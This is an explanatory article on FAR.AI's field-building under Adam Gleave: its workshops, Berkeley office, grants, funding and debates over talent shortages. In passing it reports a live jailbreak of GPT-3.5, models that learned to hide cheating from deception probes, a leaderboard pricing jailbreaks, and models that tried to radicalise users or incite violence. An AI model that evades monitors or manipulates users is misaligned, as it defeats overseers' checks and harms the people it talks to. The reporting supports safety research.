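# Adam Gleave's field-building: FAR.Labs, the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI's other programs

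## FAR.AI and its programs outside research

Adam Gleave is a computer scientist and the chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. FAR.AI works on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Gleave earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Before that, he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

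Much of FAR.AI's work is research. The rest is field-building, which means adding people, institutions, money or connections to a research field. FAR.AI houses other safety groups in a shared office called FAR.Labs, holds workshops and policy conferences, and makes grants to academics. It also helped start the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings senior Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss extreme risks from AI. The results of field-building are harder to check than those of a research paper, because the intended product is usually work that other people do later and elsewhere.

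### From engineering service to institution

FAR.AI began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, or FAR ("alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them). Four researchers at the start of their careers led it. Ethan Perez had just finished a doctorate at New York University, Gleave and Scott Emmons were doctoral candidates at Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was one at Columbia. Their launch post, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, offered other researchers "a technical team as a service". This suited researchers who had a research agenda (a set of connected studies on one problem, usually set by one lead researcher) but no engineers to carry it out. FAR would recruit, train and manage engineers and lend them to these researchers.

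The founders contrasted this with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that mostly handled operations for university labs and hired the people those labs asked for. FAR meant to be more selective. Its help was free at first, and if demand exceeded the team's capacity, the founders would support the agendas that looked most promising. They began with four agendas of their own and a trial collaboration with the labs of professors Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge.

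Part of the project predated the launch. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, had recommended $425,800 for Perez to hire and supervise four engineers working on misalignment in language models. Good Ventures, which pays out many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the grant under a different recipient, the Language Model Safety Fund. A later Open Philanthropy grant for Perez's projects refers to support in October 2021, so FAR seems to have absorbed work that Perez had already started.

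In 2022, FAR had no charitable status of its own and operated under the fiscal sponsorship of the Players Philanthropy Fund, an existing charity that received money and signed contracts on its behalf. The sponsorship did not let FAR hire employees directly, so it advertised for contractors. In one advertisement, *Operations Manager* (2022), FAR said it had six full-time-equivalent staff and expected to grow at least tenfold. The successful candidate would be the first member of its operations team.

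FAR.AI has since become an independent charity. By December 2023 Gleave ran it as chief executive, with Karl Berzins as chief operating officer, and it had largely moved from its original service to doing its own research in-house. Its year-end review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), described three "pillars": research, with 13 papers since the founding; a shared office, with about 40 members; and field-building, with events for more than 160 machine-learning researchers. FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff, and the same three-person operations team supported the researchers, ran the office and produced the events. FAR.AI justified its field-building by arguing that the field was small and needed more contributors as well as more productive ones.

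### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's best-established event is the Alignment Workshop, which lasts one or two days. FAR.AI's list of *Past Events* includes eight of these workshops, the first held in San Francisco in February 2023 with 80 researchers. People from industry labs and universities organized that first meeting, and FAR.AI appears to have taken over the series only with the second, in New Orleans that December. FAR.AI's figure of 160 people for 2023 is too low to include the San Francisco attendees, since about 140 attended in New Orleans alone. Workshops followed in Vienna and Santa Cruz in 2024, Singapore and San Diego in 2025, and London and Seoul in 2026.

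Five of the eight workshops took place alongside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main academic conferences in machine learning, when the researchers FAR.AI wants to reach are already in town. Attendance has grown slightly, from 149 in New Orleans in 2023 (Tan 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*) to more than 200 in London in 2026 (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*). Seoul drew nearly 200.

The limit is partly deliberate. FAR.AI's event page for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes participants as "top machine learning researchers, AI practitioners, and policy experts", and people apply to attend. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes how a newcomer on a research fellowship applied to the London workshop. The newcomer had to summarize past work, list questions to pursue and say who would be useful to meet. About 15 percent of the fellows on the same program who applied were invited.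 Because the series is so selective, it mostly connects people who are already in the field or close to entering it.

The New Orleans program consisted of a keynote by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, followed by 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks. Gleave gave one of the introductory talks, on the risks of advanced AI and the main research directions. Zico Kolter demonstrated a live "jailbreak", bypassing GPT-3.5's safeguards to make it explain how to hotwire a car. Participants came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities, nonprofits and government agencies. Tan credits the workshop with bringing alignment "into the mainstream". This is a large claim, published on the organizer's own site two months later and supported mainly by the guest list and the participants' good opinion of the event.

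*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap of the Seoul meeting, describes an opening panel on reliability that included Gleave, followed by talks from more than fifteen speakers. Noam Brown of OpenAI warned that a single test score can hide a jump in ability. GPT-5.5 had scored 82 percent on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79, but the older model had used much more reasoning time. He proposed testing models at several levels of computing effort and extrapolating from the results. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI described removing material on biological weapons from a model's training data, which left the model weaker on a biosecurity test even after someone tried to train the knowledge back in. She estimated that the method suits little beyond chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI reported on probes, tools that check a model's internal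 activity for signs of deception. When training penalized a model heavily for what the probe detected, the model mostly learned to hide its cheating, although at some settings it became more honest.

The Seoul speakers also included researchers from Alibaba, Fudan University and Tsinghua University. Staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and the European AI Office joined a closing discussion on regulation. Everything at the venue is off the record by default, but speakers in the main room can waive this, and FAR.AI publishes recordings of talks.

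Talks are a weak reason to fly to Seoul when anyone can watch them later, and the newcomer in London got more from the conversations. An app listed everyone present and let participants book one-to-one meetings, and the newcomer had three or four a day. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who had spent longer on the newcomer's problem of how to tell whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or merely stopped showing it. That researcher criticized the project as if reviewing a paper. The newcomer also met a possible collaborator by chance over coffee. This is a single account, written within weeks by someone pleased to have been there, but it shows how a workshop could change what a person works on.

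Good Ventures lists a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 per participant if the workshop had no other funding.

### Policy conferences and smaller workshops

In 2025 FAR.AI started the Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference, which brings technical researchers together with people who write or influence laws. FAR.AI organized the first one in Washington at the end of May 2025 with three think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. Gleave's newsletter *Building Bridges* (2025) reports more than 150 participants. Speakers included Bill Foster, a member of Congress, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. A second Washington conference followed in March 2026. FAR.AI's calendar of *Events* lists the first European edition in Brussels in February 2027, timed for six months after the EU's AI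 Office gains powers to enforce the AI Act, and a third Washington conference in April 2027.

FAR.AI also runs workshops on single topics, often for or with other organizations. It has twice held ControlConf, a conference on "AI control", which studies how to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. In November 2025 it held a workshop for journalists with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In May 2026 FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety gathered more than 100 researchers and engineers to work on what *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes as the question of how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence about an AI system without free access to its inner workings.

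A small workshop can produce a more definite result than a large one. In April 2024 FAR.AI brought to Berkeley a group of scientists who had separately arrived at similar ideas for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The workshop produced a joint position paper on what they called "Guaranteed Safe AI".

### Grants to academics

FAR.AI also does regranting, in which a funder gives a lump sum to an organization closer to the field and lets it choose the recipients. FAR.AI's *Programs* page confirms that Coefficient Giving provided $12 million for this. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, a copy of the funder's record, dates the award to June 2024.

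FAR.AI lists four current grants:

- Nicholas Tomlin, at Berkeley, is looking for ways to explain the decisions of AI systems that outplay humans at games such as chess and Go.
- Wenbo Guo, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is building automated tests of language models, including AI agents that invent hostile prompts.
- Ashwinee Panda, at the University of Maryland, works on making safety training hold up against jailbreaks, against attackers who write the opening of a model's answer for it, and against retraining.
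- Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, studies several ways in which very capable systems fail, among them corrupted training data and instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

The list is close to FAR.AI's own research, which has long covered attacks on AI systems and the weaknesses of superhuman Go programs. This fits FAR.AI's current description of its workshops and grants as ways to build a wider field around ideas that start in-house.

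FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts "with a strong track record" because, it says, it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. That reason is plausible for a small organization, since screening by expert recommendation takes little effort. But nominations also favor people whom established researchers already know, which is in tension with the aim of bringing new contributors into the field.

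FAR.AI has promised to open the process with public requests for proposals, but there is no sign that it has. In June 2026 FAR.AI said on its *Grantmaking* page that the calls would come "soon". In October the page had the same wording and listed the same four grants, although it used the funder's new name. FAR.AI gives no amounts for individual grants, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the $12 million it has committed.

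### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving has been the main supporter throughout. It gave $625,000 in general support in December 2022 and $2.16 million over three years in April 2024. That same month, it also gave $1.8 million over two years specifically for field-building, which covered events, outreach and related programs then called FAR Futures (Open Philanthropy, *FAR AI — AI Field Building*). The shared office has separate funding.

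FAR.AI's funding became much larger in 2025. In the autumn newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), Gleave announced that FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million and would double its staff within 18 months. The fuller announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as principal supporters. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, set up a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year, and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two.

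Most of the headline figure seems to have come from one donor. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's record, shows a single grant of $28.675 million from Coefficient Giving in September 2025, spread over three years. If the total was close to $30 million, this grant made up about 95 percent of it, and FAR.AI's description of its funders as "diverse" fits their number better than their shares of the money. Little of the sum is plainly for events. The funder's description names the research team, internships and fellowships, and the governance team. Fellowships count as field-building, but the grant mainly expands FAR.AI's research. Of the three yearly workshops, FAR.AI has listed only London and Seoul for 2026.

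On July 30, 2026, FAR.AI announced an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States, in the press release *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026). The office is meant to combine research with events and partnerships across Asia. FAR.AI is already working with Singapore's media regulator to test how chatbots try to persuade people, and it has worked with the country's cybersecurity agency on the security of AI agents. FAR.AI did not say how many people would work at the office.

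## What Gleave says the field lacks, and who disagrees

In August 2019, when he was still a doctoral student, Gleave did not know whether field-building worked. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had asked why he was fairly optimistic about the technology. One of his reasons, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), was that ordinary AI researchers would take up safety problems on their own as those problems came closer. He thought that people who had never heard of AI safety already did most of the relevant work. He could not say whether trying to speed this up, for instance by writing position papers or training more graduate students, would change what researchers work on, or how much of a safety researcher's time it deserved. He said he would "love someone to study it".

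Gleave put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm at 60 to 70 percent if there were no dedicated safety movement. He thought the figure might fall to 30 or 40 percent if the movement kept growing at its current pace, and to between 10 and 20 percent in the best case. He stressed that he was very unsure of these numbers.

### Engineers for other people's research

Gleave made a more specific complaint in July 2022, when he and his co-founders announced the Fund for Alignment Research. They said that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution through which to find and hire them, and that many talented people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way into the field.

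Gleave also worried that good ideas were not being properly tested. In 2022 he saw large teams working on only a few agendas, mainly interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Most other agendas had only one to three researchers each. He believed some of these deserved a much larger effort and lacked only institutional support. He did not blame the big organizations, because he thought it made sense for them to concentrate on their own agendas.

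Lending engineers to researchers was meant to address both shortages at once. The researcher would get a collaborator without running a hiring round. The engineer, typically on a contract of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, would get experience, mentoring and contacts. FAR would then put more resources into the agendas that went well. It planned to charge heavy users at cost once the free period ended, and to help them raise the money if necessary.

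FAR picked both the engineers and the agendas, so its model depended much more on its own judgment than the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's did. FAR also worked mainly with individuals rather than whole labs.

In 2022 Gleave said FAR might eventually employ some or all of the lead researchers itself, and by December 2023 it had largely moved to in-house research. FAR.AI, which then had five technical staff, said in *What's New at FAR.AI* that it wished it could help more agendas but that its researchers and engineers were short of time. It was still looking for agendas too large for an individual academic and of no interest to companies, so its view of the gap had hardly changed. But it had found that an institution could not fill the gap without more skilled people, which is close to what its critics say is missing.

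### Three ideas from 2023

Gleave suggested three other projects in an October 2023 interview on the AGI Show podcast, *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*. The episode notes list them as "ideas for impact": an agency to support safety researchers, a computing cluster for them, and a "consumer report" on the safety of AI models. They were not necessarily plans for FAR.AI, but FAR.AI has since built versions of two.

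The agency is the only one of these that FAR.AI has not built. Its original engineering service came closest, but FAR.AI was already moving away from that. The shared office and the grants also support other people's research, but neither provides a researcher with an engineer.

By the end of 2023, FAR.AI had its own computing cluster, called "flamingo", which it opened to its staff and to partner organizations. Independent researchers would need a connection to FAR.AI or one of its partners to use it, so access is narrower than it would be with a cluster for the whole field.

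The consumer report took almost three years. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a public ranking of how well AI models resist misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable way to get each of four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates were below $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only $24 for Grok's weakest area. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It also published a minimum standard consisting entirely of defenses that some developers already use.

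Prices make the models easy to compare, as a consumer report should. But the ranking covers only one aspect of safety, and only some methods of attack. Gleave discussed it in August 2026 on a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), FAR.AI can still find universal jailbreaks for closed models with methods the ranking doesn't cover, although this takes a week or more. The ranking is also more useful to governments and developers than to ordinary customers, few of whom choose a chatbot based on how well it resists misuse by terrorists.

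### The dropped baton

In March 2024, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan called research leads "one of the key talent bottlenecks in AI safety" in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. A research lead comes up with ideas, picks out the good ones and decides what to do when results come in. The post, which mainly gives Gleave's opinions, estimates that people need about five years to learn this. A mentor speeds up the learning, because an experienced researcher can often tell within a meeting whether an idea is promising, while testing it can take six months. Gleave recommended a doctorate because few people have both the ability and the time to teach this skill.

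One commenter objected that many doctoral programs teach bad methods and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs, but he thought that even a doctorate under a mediocre adviser teaches useful habits, such as repeating an experiment several times and reporting the uncertainty. He often found these habits missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither that training nor close mentoring.

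The post also allowed that the field might not need many more agendas. If the existing approaches were roughly sufficient, the most valuable work might be to implement and scale them. By September 2025 Gleave had moved much closer to this position. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, he told Labenz that safety nonprofits usually choose one niche, develop something and try to pass it on, but "the baton just gets dropped" because nobody is there to take it.

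His answer was for one organization to work at every stage. He illustrated this with FAR.AI's research on deception, which used a lie detector in training to make models more honest:

1. FAR.AI's researchers test the idea on a small scale.
2. Where an idea needs more people than one team has, FAR.AI holds events to build a research field around it.
3. Engineers repeat the work on some of the largest models whose weights are public, and try to defeat the method by deliberately training deceptive models.
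4. FAR.AI shows developers that the resulting models are better than the originals and encourages them to adopt the technique.
5. It then asks governments to include the technique, or anything at least as good, in their guidelines.

Gleave compared this to a startup, which needs a sales team as well as engineers. FAR.AI now says its goal is to close what it calls the "research-adoption gap" between inventing a safety technique and getting developers or governments to use it.

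The lie-detector work has reached the third stage. FAR.AI's *News* page reports a June 2026 study of Llama and Qwen models in which undetected deception fell as the models got larger, but only if the detector's training data covered the kind of material used to train the model. That condition could matter a good deal to a developer whose models handle almost every subject.

In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, delivered at FAR.AI's workshop that December, Gleave (2025) explained why adoption had become more urgent. He said that more companies in more countries were building models at or near the frontier, that criminals would choose whichever was least secure, and that international regulation was mostly absent. He therefore wanted safety techniques "so good that everyone would want to use them", as had happened with RLHF. He also wanted buyers to be able to compare models.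 Many people, he said, would accept a slightly less capable model that did not lie about having finished a task, but they had no way to tell which model that was. The leaderboard does not yet provide that information.

RLHF is a hard precedent to match because it makes models more useful to nearly all paying customers. A safeguard against biological weapons offers most customers no such benefit. Gleave had acknowledged this problem in September, when he said governments might have to require or encourage measures that help the whole field but no particular company.

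Adoption can also be temporary. FAR.AI's persuasion tests suggest that an outside group can get a company to change a product, but that the company may not carry the change over to the next one. In 2025 FAR.AI found that leading models would try to talk users into radical views or incite them to violence, and it reported this to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, newer versions attempted this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The then-current version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was among those that improved. But in February 2026 FAR.AI reported that Gemini 3 Pro went along with almost any persuasion request in its tests, while GPT and Claude models had continued to improve.

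By August 2026 Gleave was also concerned about how little power outside testers have. On *AI in the AM*, he agreed with Labenz that they depend on companies inviting them back. FAR.AI will not sign anything that restricts its right to comment on a publicly released model. Gleave wanted standard terms for outside testing, such as how long it lasts and what testers must keep confidential. He also pointed to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The new body would have a mostly independent board and the power to withdraw a model's certification.

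FAR.AI's relationship with other researchers has changed along with Gleave's view of what the field lacks. It began by providing staff for other people's research agendas, but its events and grants are now meant to build a field around "our initial ideas". FAR.AI also promises to scale up the best ideas from elsewhere, and it has helped run conferences on AI control, a research area that another nonprofit, Redwood Research, pioneered. Still, an independent researcher whose agenda does not interest FAR.AI can expect less from it than the founders originally hoped to offer.

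### Too few senior researchers

The main rival view is that the field is short of experienced people. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others holds back technical organizations. Each can mentor only so many juniors well, so more money does not automatically lead to more research. Organizations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Promising newcomers then struggle to get the experience they need to become senior.

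AI may be making this worse. Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because juniors often accept bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations also expected people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

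On this account, FAR.AI's first diagnosis is partly out of date. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. FAR.AI's plan to train at least 20 fellows a year would add about one percent to that number, and those fellows would also need mentors. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, but the people who get in seem to find work. MATS says that 80 percent of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though MATS is unusually prestigious, so other programs may do worse.

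Gleave agrees with much of this and has himself called research leads a bottleneck. Teichman's findings about AI companies are a harder challenge to Gleave's current view. In these companies, one group researches safety methods and another builds them into products. The second group has to improve one aspect of a model without harming others, such as its accuracy or coding ability. Teichman found that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs", and that companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. If so, FAR.AI can show that a technique works on a large public model and still not know whether it will work in a commercial one. The last part of the pipeline would depend on people inside the companies.

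MATS has an interest in the answer because it trains researchers, and it appealed for donations at the end of the report. Teichman presented his findings as impressions from interviews rather than measurements. MATS told a reader that it had not specifically checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up.

### Managers and operations staff

Others think the field has put too much effort into producing researchers and too little into the people who run organizations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds few programs that train generalists, even though operations jobs are among the hardest to fill. Some vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer considers suitable. A good head of operations might enable an organization to hire several more researchers. The review also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI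 safety. FAR.AI's own limited capacity to assess proposals is consistent with a shortage of grantmakers.

A survey by the careers organization 80,000 Hours supports part of this. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that employers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Senior researchers were not on the list. The summary gives no counts, so it does not show which shortage was worst, but it suggests that the answer depends on who is asked.

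Who an organization most needs to hire also depends on its size. MATS's 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, drew on 31 interviews and found that technical groups with fewer than 10 staff mostly wanted people to run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 staff also prioritized managers and communicators. Similarly, as FAR.AI prepared to double in size in September 2025, Gleave said its most important hire of the year was probably a chief operating officer.

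Some of the shortage may come from how employers search. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside AI safety and the closely related effective altruism movement. Readers disputed this, and one pointed to the environmental, labor and health movements, which have employed organizers for decades. The review's response is that such people exist but are hard to find. Some of the review's evidence is also weak, since it relies heavily on MATS and a few funders, some of its data is unpublished, and its author had been in the field for only four months.

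### One organization or several

A shortage of skilled people also strengthens the argument for specialized organizations. A group that does one thing can put its few experienced staff where they are most useful. A broad organization has to recruit researchers, engineers, event staff and policy experts, and find leaders who can judge all of them. Gleave conceded in the September 2025 interview that specialists "can be much more focused", and said he would love to have more competitors so that FAR.AI did not have to do so many things.

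Breadth also creates conflicts of interest. Gleave said that FAR.AI was on good terms with AI companies and governments because it had no "hard power" over them. If it became a regulator, it would lose some of its ability to bring them together and advise them. FAR.AI has already taken a step in that direction with its leaderboard, which publicly ranks companies that FAR.AI also advises and hopes will adopt its techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports one of FAR.AI's funders, the AI Safety Fund. Gleave was willing to move either a future regulatory arm or the events into a separate organization. The Safe AI Forum had set a precedent by becoming independent of FAR.AI that May.

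Gleave accepts that senior researchers are scarce and that focus has advantages. But unlike the specialists, he doubts that separate organizations will reliably pass work to one another, and he gives more weight than MATS does to what happens after the research is done.

AI control is an awkward case for his argument. Redwood Research pioneered it, FAR.AI helped to build a field around it, and by May 2026 FAR.AI was saying on its *News* page that leading companies were putting it into practice. FAR.AI co-hosts the control conference, so it has reason to be generous about the field's progress. But if its description is right, several organizations, including FAR.AI, successfully handed the work on from one to another without any of them owning the whole process.

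Surveys of employers cannot settle the matter, because they show which jobs are hard to fill, not which safety techniques go unused. Gleave did not say in the interview how many promising techniques had gone unused. A more direct test of his claim than another hiring survey would be to trace a few dozen such techniques, recording who took each one to developers and whether it was still in use after the next model release.

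## FAR.Labs, the shared office in Berkeley

FAR.AI accepts people and organizations at FAR.Labs, in downtown Berkeley, if they work on technical AI safety, AI governance, or related activities such as advocacy and fundraising. Researchers do not have to share FAR.AI's interests. This makes the office closer to the founders' original idea of supporting other people's research than most of what FAR.AI does now.

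### A replacement for an older office

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs in March 2023, as it was losing its previous office. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, had run an office in Berkeley since August 2021 for people concerned with existential risks and for the effective altruism and rationalist communities. FAR.AI, AI Impacts and a company called Encultured had their main offices there. In late January 2023, Lightcone told its users that the office would close on March 24. Habryka and Pace (2023), who helped run it, published their reasons for closing it in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

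One commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* understood that the departing organizations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone. That fits the timing of Open Philanthropy's first grant for FAR.Labs, $280,000, apparently made in March 2023. By the end of that year, both FAR.AI and AI Impacts were working there. With funders this willing, the first members would probably have found desks elsewhere in Berkeley if FAR.Labs had not opened, so its main contribution at the start was to keep some of them together.

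### Members and terms

FAR.AI spent the first six months arranging the premises, food and equipment, and then invited applications. In the open call, *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023), it reported about 30 members, most of them from four "anchor" organizations. It wanted to add one to three organizations and a handful of individuals, for a total of 40 to 50 people. Membership reached 40 by December 2023, when the tenants included FAR.AI, AI Impacts, MATS and several independent researchers.

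The office has stayed about that size. FAR.AI reported 40 to 50 members for 2024 and "over 40" people in a 2025 job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*. Over the same period, FAR.AI's staff grew from 12 to more than 30. Some staff may work elsewhere, and FAR.AI does not say how many members are its employees. But if most of the new staff took desks at FAR.Labs, the number of outsiders there has fallen.

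It is also unclear which organizations are members now. A recent version of FAR.AI's *Programs* page shows the logo of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds tools for forecasting and estimation. Another version has no list of members.

Members get a desk with a large monitor, fast internet, and lunch and dinner every day. They can book rooms ranging from one-person call booths to an event space for 50. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks. Anyone staying longer pays for membership. FAR.AI says it sets the price to cover operating costs, but the *Programs* page does not list it. There is no sign that these terms changed in 2026.

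The most regular event is a weekly seminar, which FAR.AI also streams online. Early speakers came from AI Impacts, Oxford University and the research group Rethink Priorities. In a late 2025 newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI released recordings of talks by researchers from four other safety organizations: Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

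FAR.Labs has also tried to reach people outside the field. Twenty people attended a pilot discussion it held with Ai Salon, a group that organizes small conversations about AI, on why warnings about extreme risks often fail to move the public. Another discussion in the series was about whether wealthy donors' priorities favor some safety research over the rest. That question is relevant to FAR.Labs itself, which relies heavily on one donor.

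### The training promised for 2024

In the open call, FAR.AI promised that, as well as desks, it would offer programs from 2024 to develop research and operations skills, for members and for others working on AI safety. It was "particularly excited" about training people to build and manage larger teams. If this training had worked, it would have addressed the shortage of managers that several of Gleave's critics describe.

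FAR.AI seems to have done something different. In its tax return for 2024, republished by the charity-data site Siviq, it described two programs at the office, the weekly seminar and a "team-in-residence" scheme for new organizations, but did not mention management training. A residence could have included advice on running a team, but FAR.AI did not say what the teams received, how many took part or what became of them.

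The residence scheme does fit another aim FAR.AI set in 2023, which was to help early-stage organizations. The first tenants were a poor match because they were not new. AI Impacts had interviewed Gleave in 2019, and MATS had run its training program from Lightcone's office before FAR.Labs existed.

### What the office costs

Open Philanthropy followed its first grant with a much larger one in 2024, recommending $1.7 million over three years for FAR.Labs, according to Good Ventures. That is about $567,000 a year, or roughly $14,000 for each of 40 members, on top of whatever members pay.

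The full cost is about twice as high. FAR.AI reported spending $1,142,509 on the office and its programs in 2024, or about $23,000 to $29,000 for each of 40 to 50 members. These per-member figures are rough because the total includes seminars, visitors and the residence scheme, and some of the people who benefited were not members.

In 2023 FAR.AI said that the office ran at cost or at a slight loss. It wanted members' fees to cover the full cost of running the office day to day, while grants paid for programs, visitors and workshops. FAR.AI's 2024 accounts show total earned revenue of $429,091, which is 38 percent of what it spent on FAR.Labs that year, so fees appear to have fallen well short of the total. Some of that revenue may have come from other work, since FAR.AI also charges for consulting, according to *We are committed to transparency*.

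It is less clear whether fees covered the daily running costs. Across the whole organization, FAR.AI spent $517,275 on premises in 2024, more than its total earned revenue, and another $433,422 on meals and catering, some of it presumably for conferences. FAR.AI also uses the office itself, and any rent it charges its own research team would not appear as income. Part of the apparent subsidy to FAR.Labs is therefore the cost of housing FAR.AI, which would need an office anyway. Calculating how much of the subsidy goes to outsiders would require knowing how many there are and what they pay.

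For comparison, Lightcone paid about $70,000 a month for rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Including staff time, the total was about $1.4 million a year. More than 100 people had more or less permanent access, though many did not use the office as their main workplace. Habryka and Pace thought the rent was about one and a half times as high as necessary, because they had started in a WeWork and kept putting off a long lease.

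### What a shared office is supposed to achieve

The practical argument for FAR.Labs is that one operator can find premises, arrange meals and buy equipment for several small groups, which would otherwise each have to do this themselves. It is easy to believe that this work would burden a small group, since FAR.AI had an operations team and still described its first six months at FAR.Labs mainly as getting the basics in place. A group of three researchers would have had nobody to spare for it.

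It is less certain that sharing saves money. FAR.AI has not compared its costs with what its members would pay elsewhere. The office space page of Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, lists a permanent desk at $800 a month ($9,600 a year), including meeting rooms, a gym and subsidized meals. FAR.Labs spends more than twice as much per member, although it provides two meals a day and runs more programs for a single field. Mox's price may also be lower than its costs.

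FAR.AI also claims, more ambitiously, that people who work side by side learn from one another and start projects together. This would justify a subsidy even if the desks were expensive. But in its announcements and 2024 tax return, FAR.AI names no collaboration that began at FAR.Labs. The seminar spreads knowledge, but people can watch it from anywhere.

The best evidence on this point comes from Lightcone's office, and it is mixed. Pace saw few new projects come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. He thought members did not invest much in one another, apart from a few, such as those who organized a series of mathematics talks. But one user who spent a summer there on the MATS program estimated that talking to so many researchers had more than tripled their rate of learning.

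Both accounts could be right. Newcomers have the most to gain from asking an experienced researcher a question over lunch, while established researchers mostly know already whom they want to work with. If so, FAR.Labs would do the most good by hosting trainees and short-term visitors, and its four free weeks may be a better use of donors' money than cheap desks for established groups. FAR.AI could check this by asking members which projects began at the office. That would take little extra effort, since the 2025 advertisement said the office manager would track members' satisfaction and how they used the space.

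### Lightcone's case against offices

Habryka and Pace had different reasons for closing their office. Pace's were mostly practical. Running an office at a second site took up much of the team's time, and it left little room to experiment because people who had moved in expected a stable place to work. He would have preferred something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different groups and perhaps a small office for independent researchers.

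He also disliked how the office chose its users. Lightcone had invited many people because they were in good standing with the effective altruism movement or had money from its main funders, and he doubted that this was much evidence of their ethics or the quality of their work. Habryka regretted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people. He feared that the office had strengthened a social hierarchy, and noted that several promising researchers said they thought more clearly away from Berkeley.

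Habryka's main objection was that an office that makes a community more productive is valuable only if the community is doing good, and he no longer trusted that it was. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, added to his doubts. He also believed that people worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so sped up the technology they feared.

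This argument would apply to FAR.Labs even if everyone there produced excellent research. It also conflicts directly with Gleave's view of how safety research should succeed, because his model of a widely adopted safety technique is RLHF. Habryka suspected that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, drawn in investment and perhaps started a race between Microsoft and Google. If he was right, wide adoption can make a safety technique more dangerous, and helping researchers work faster could do good or harm depending on which techniques they produce.

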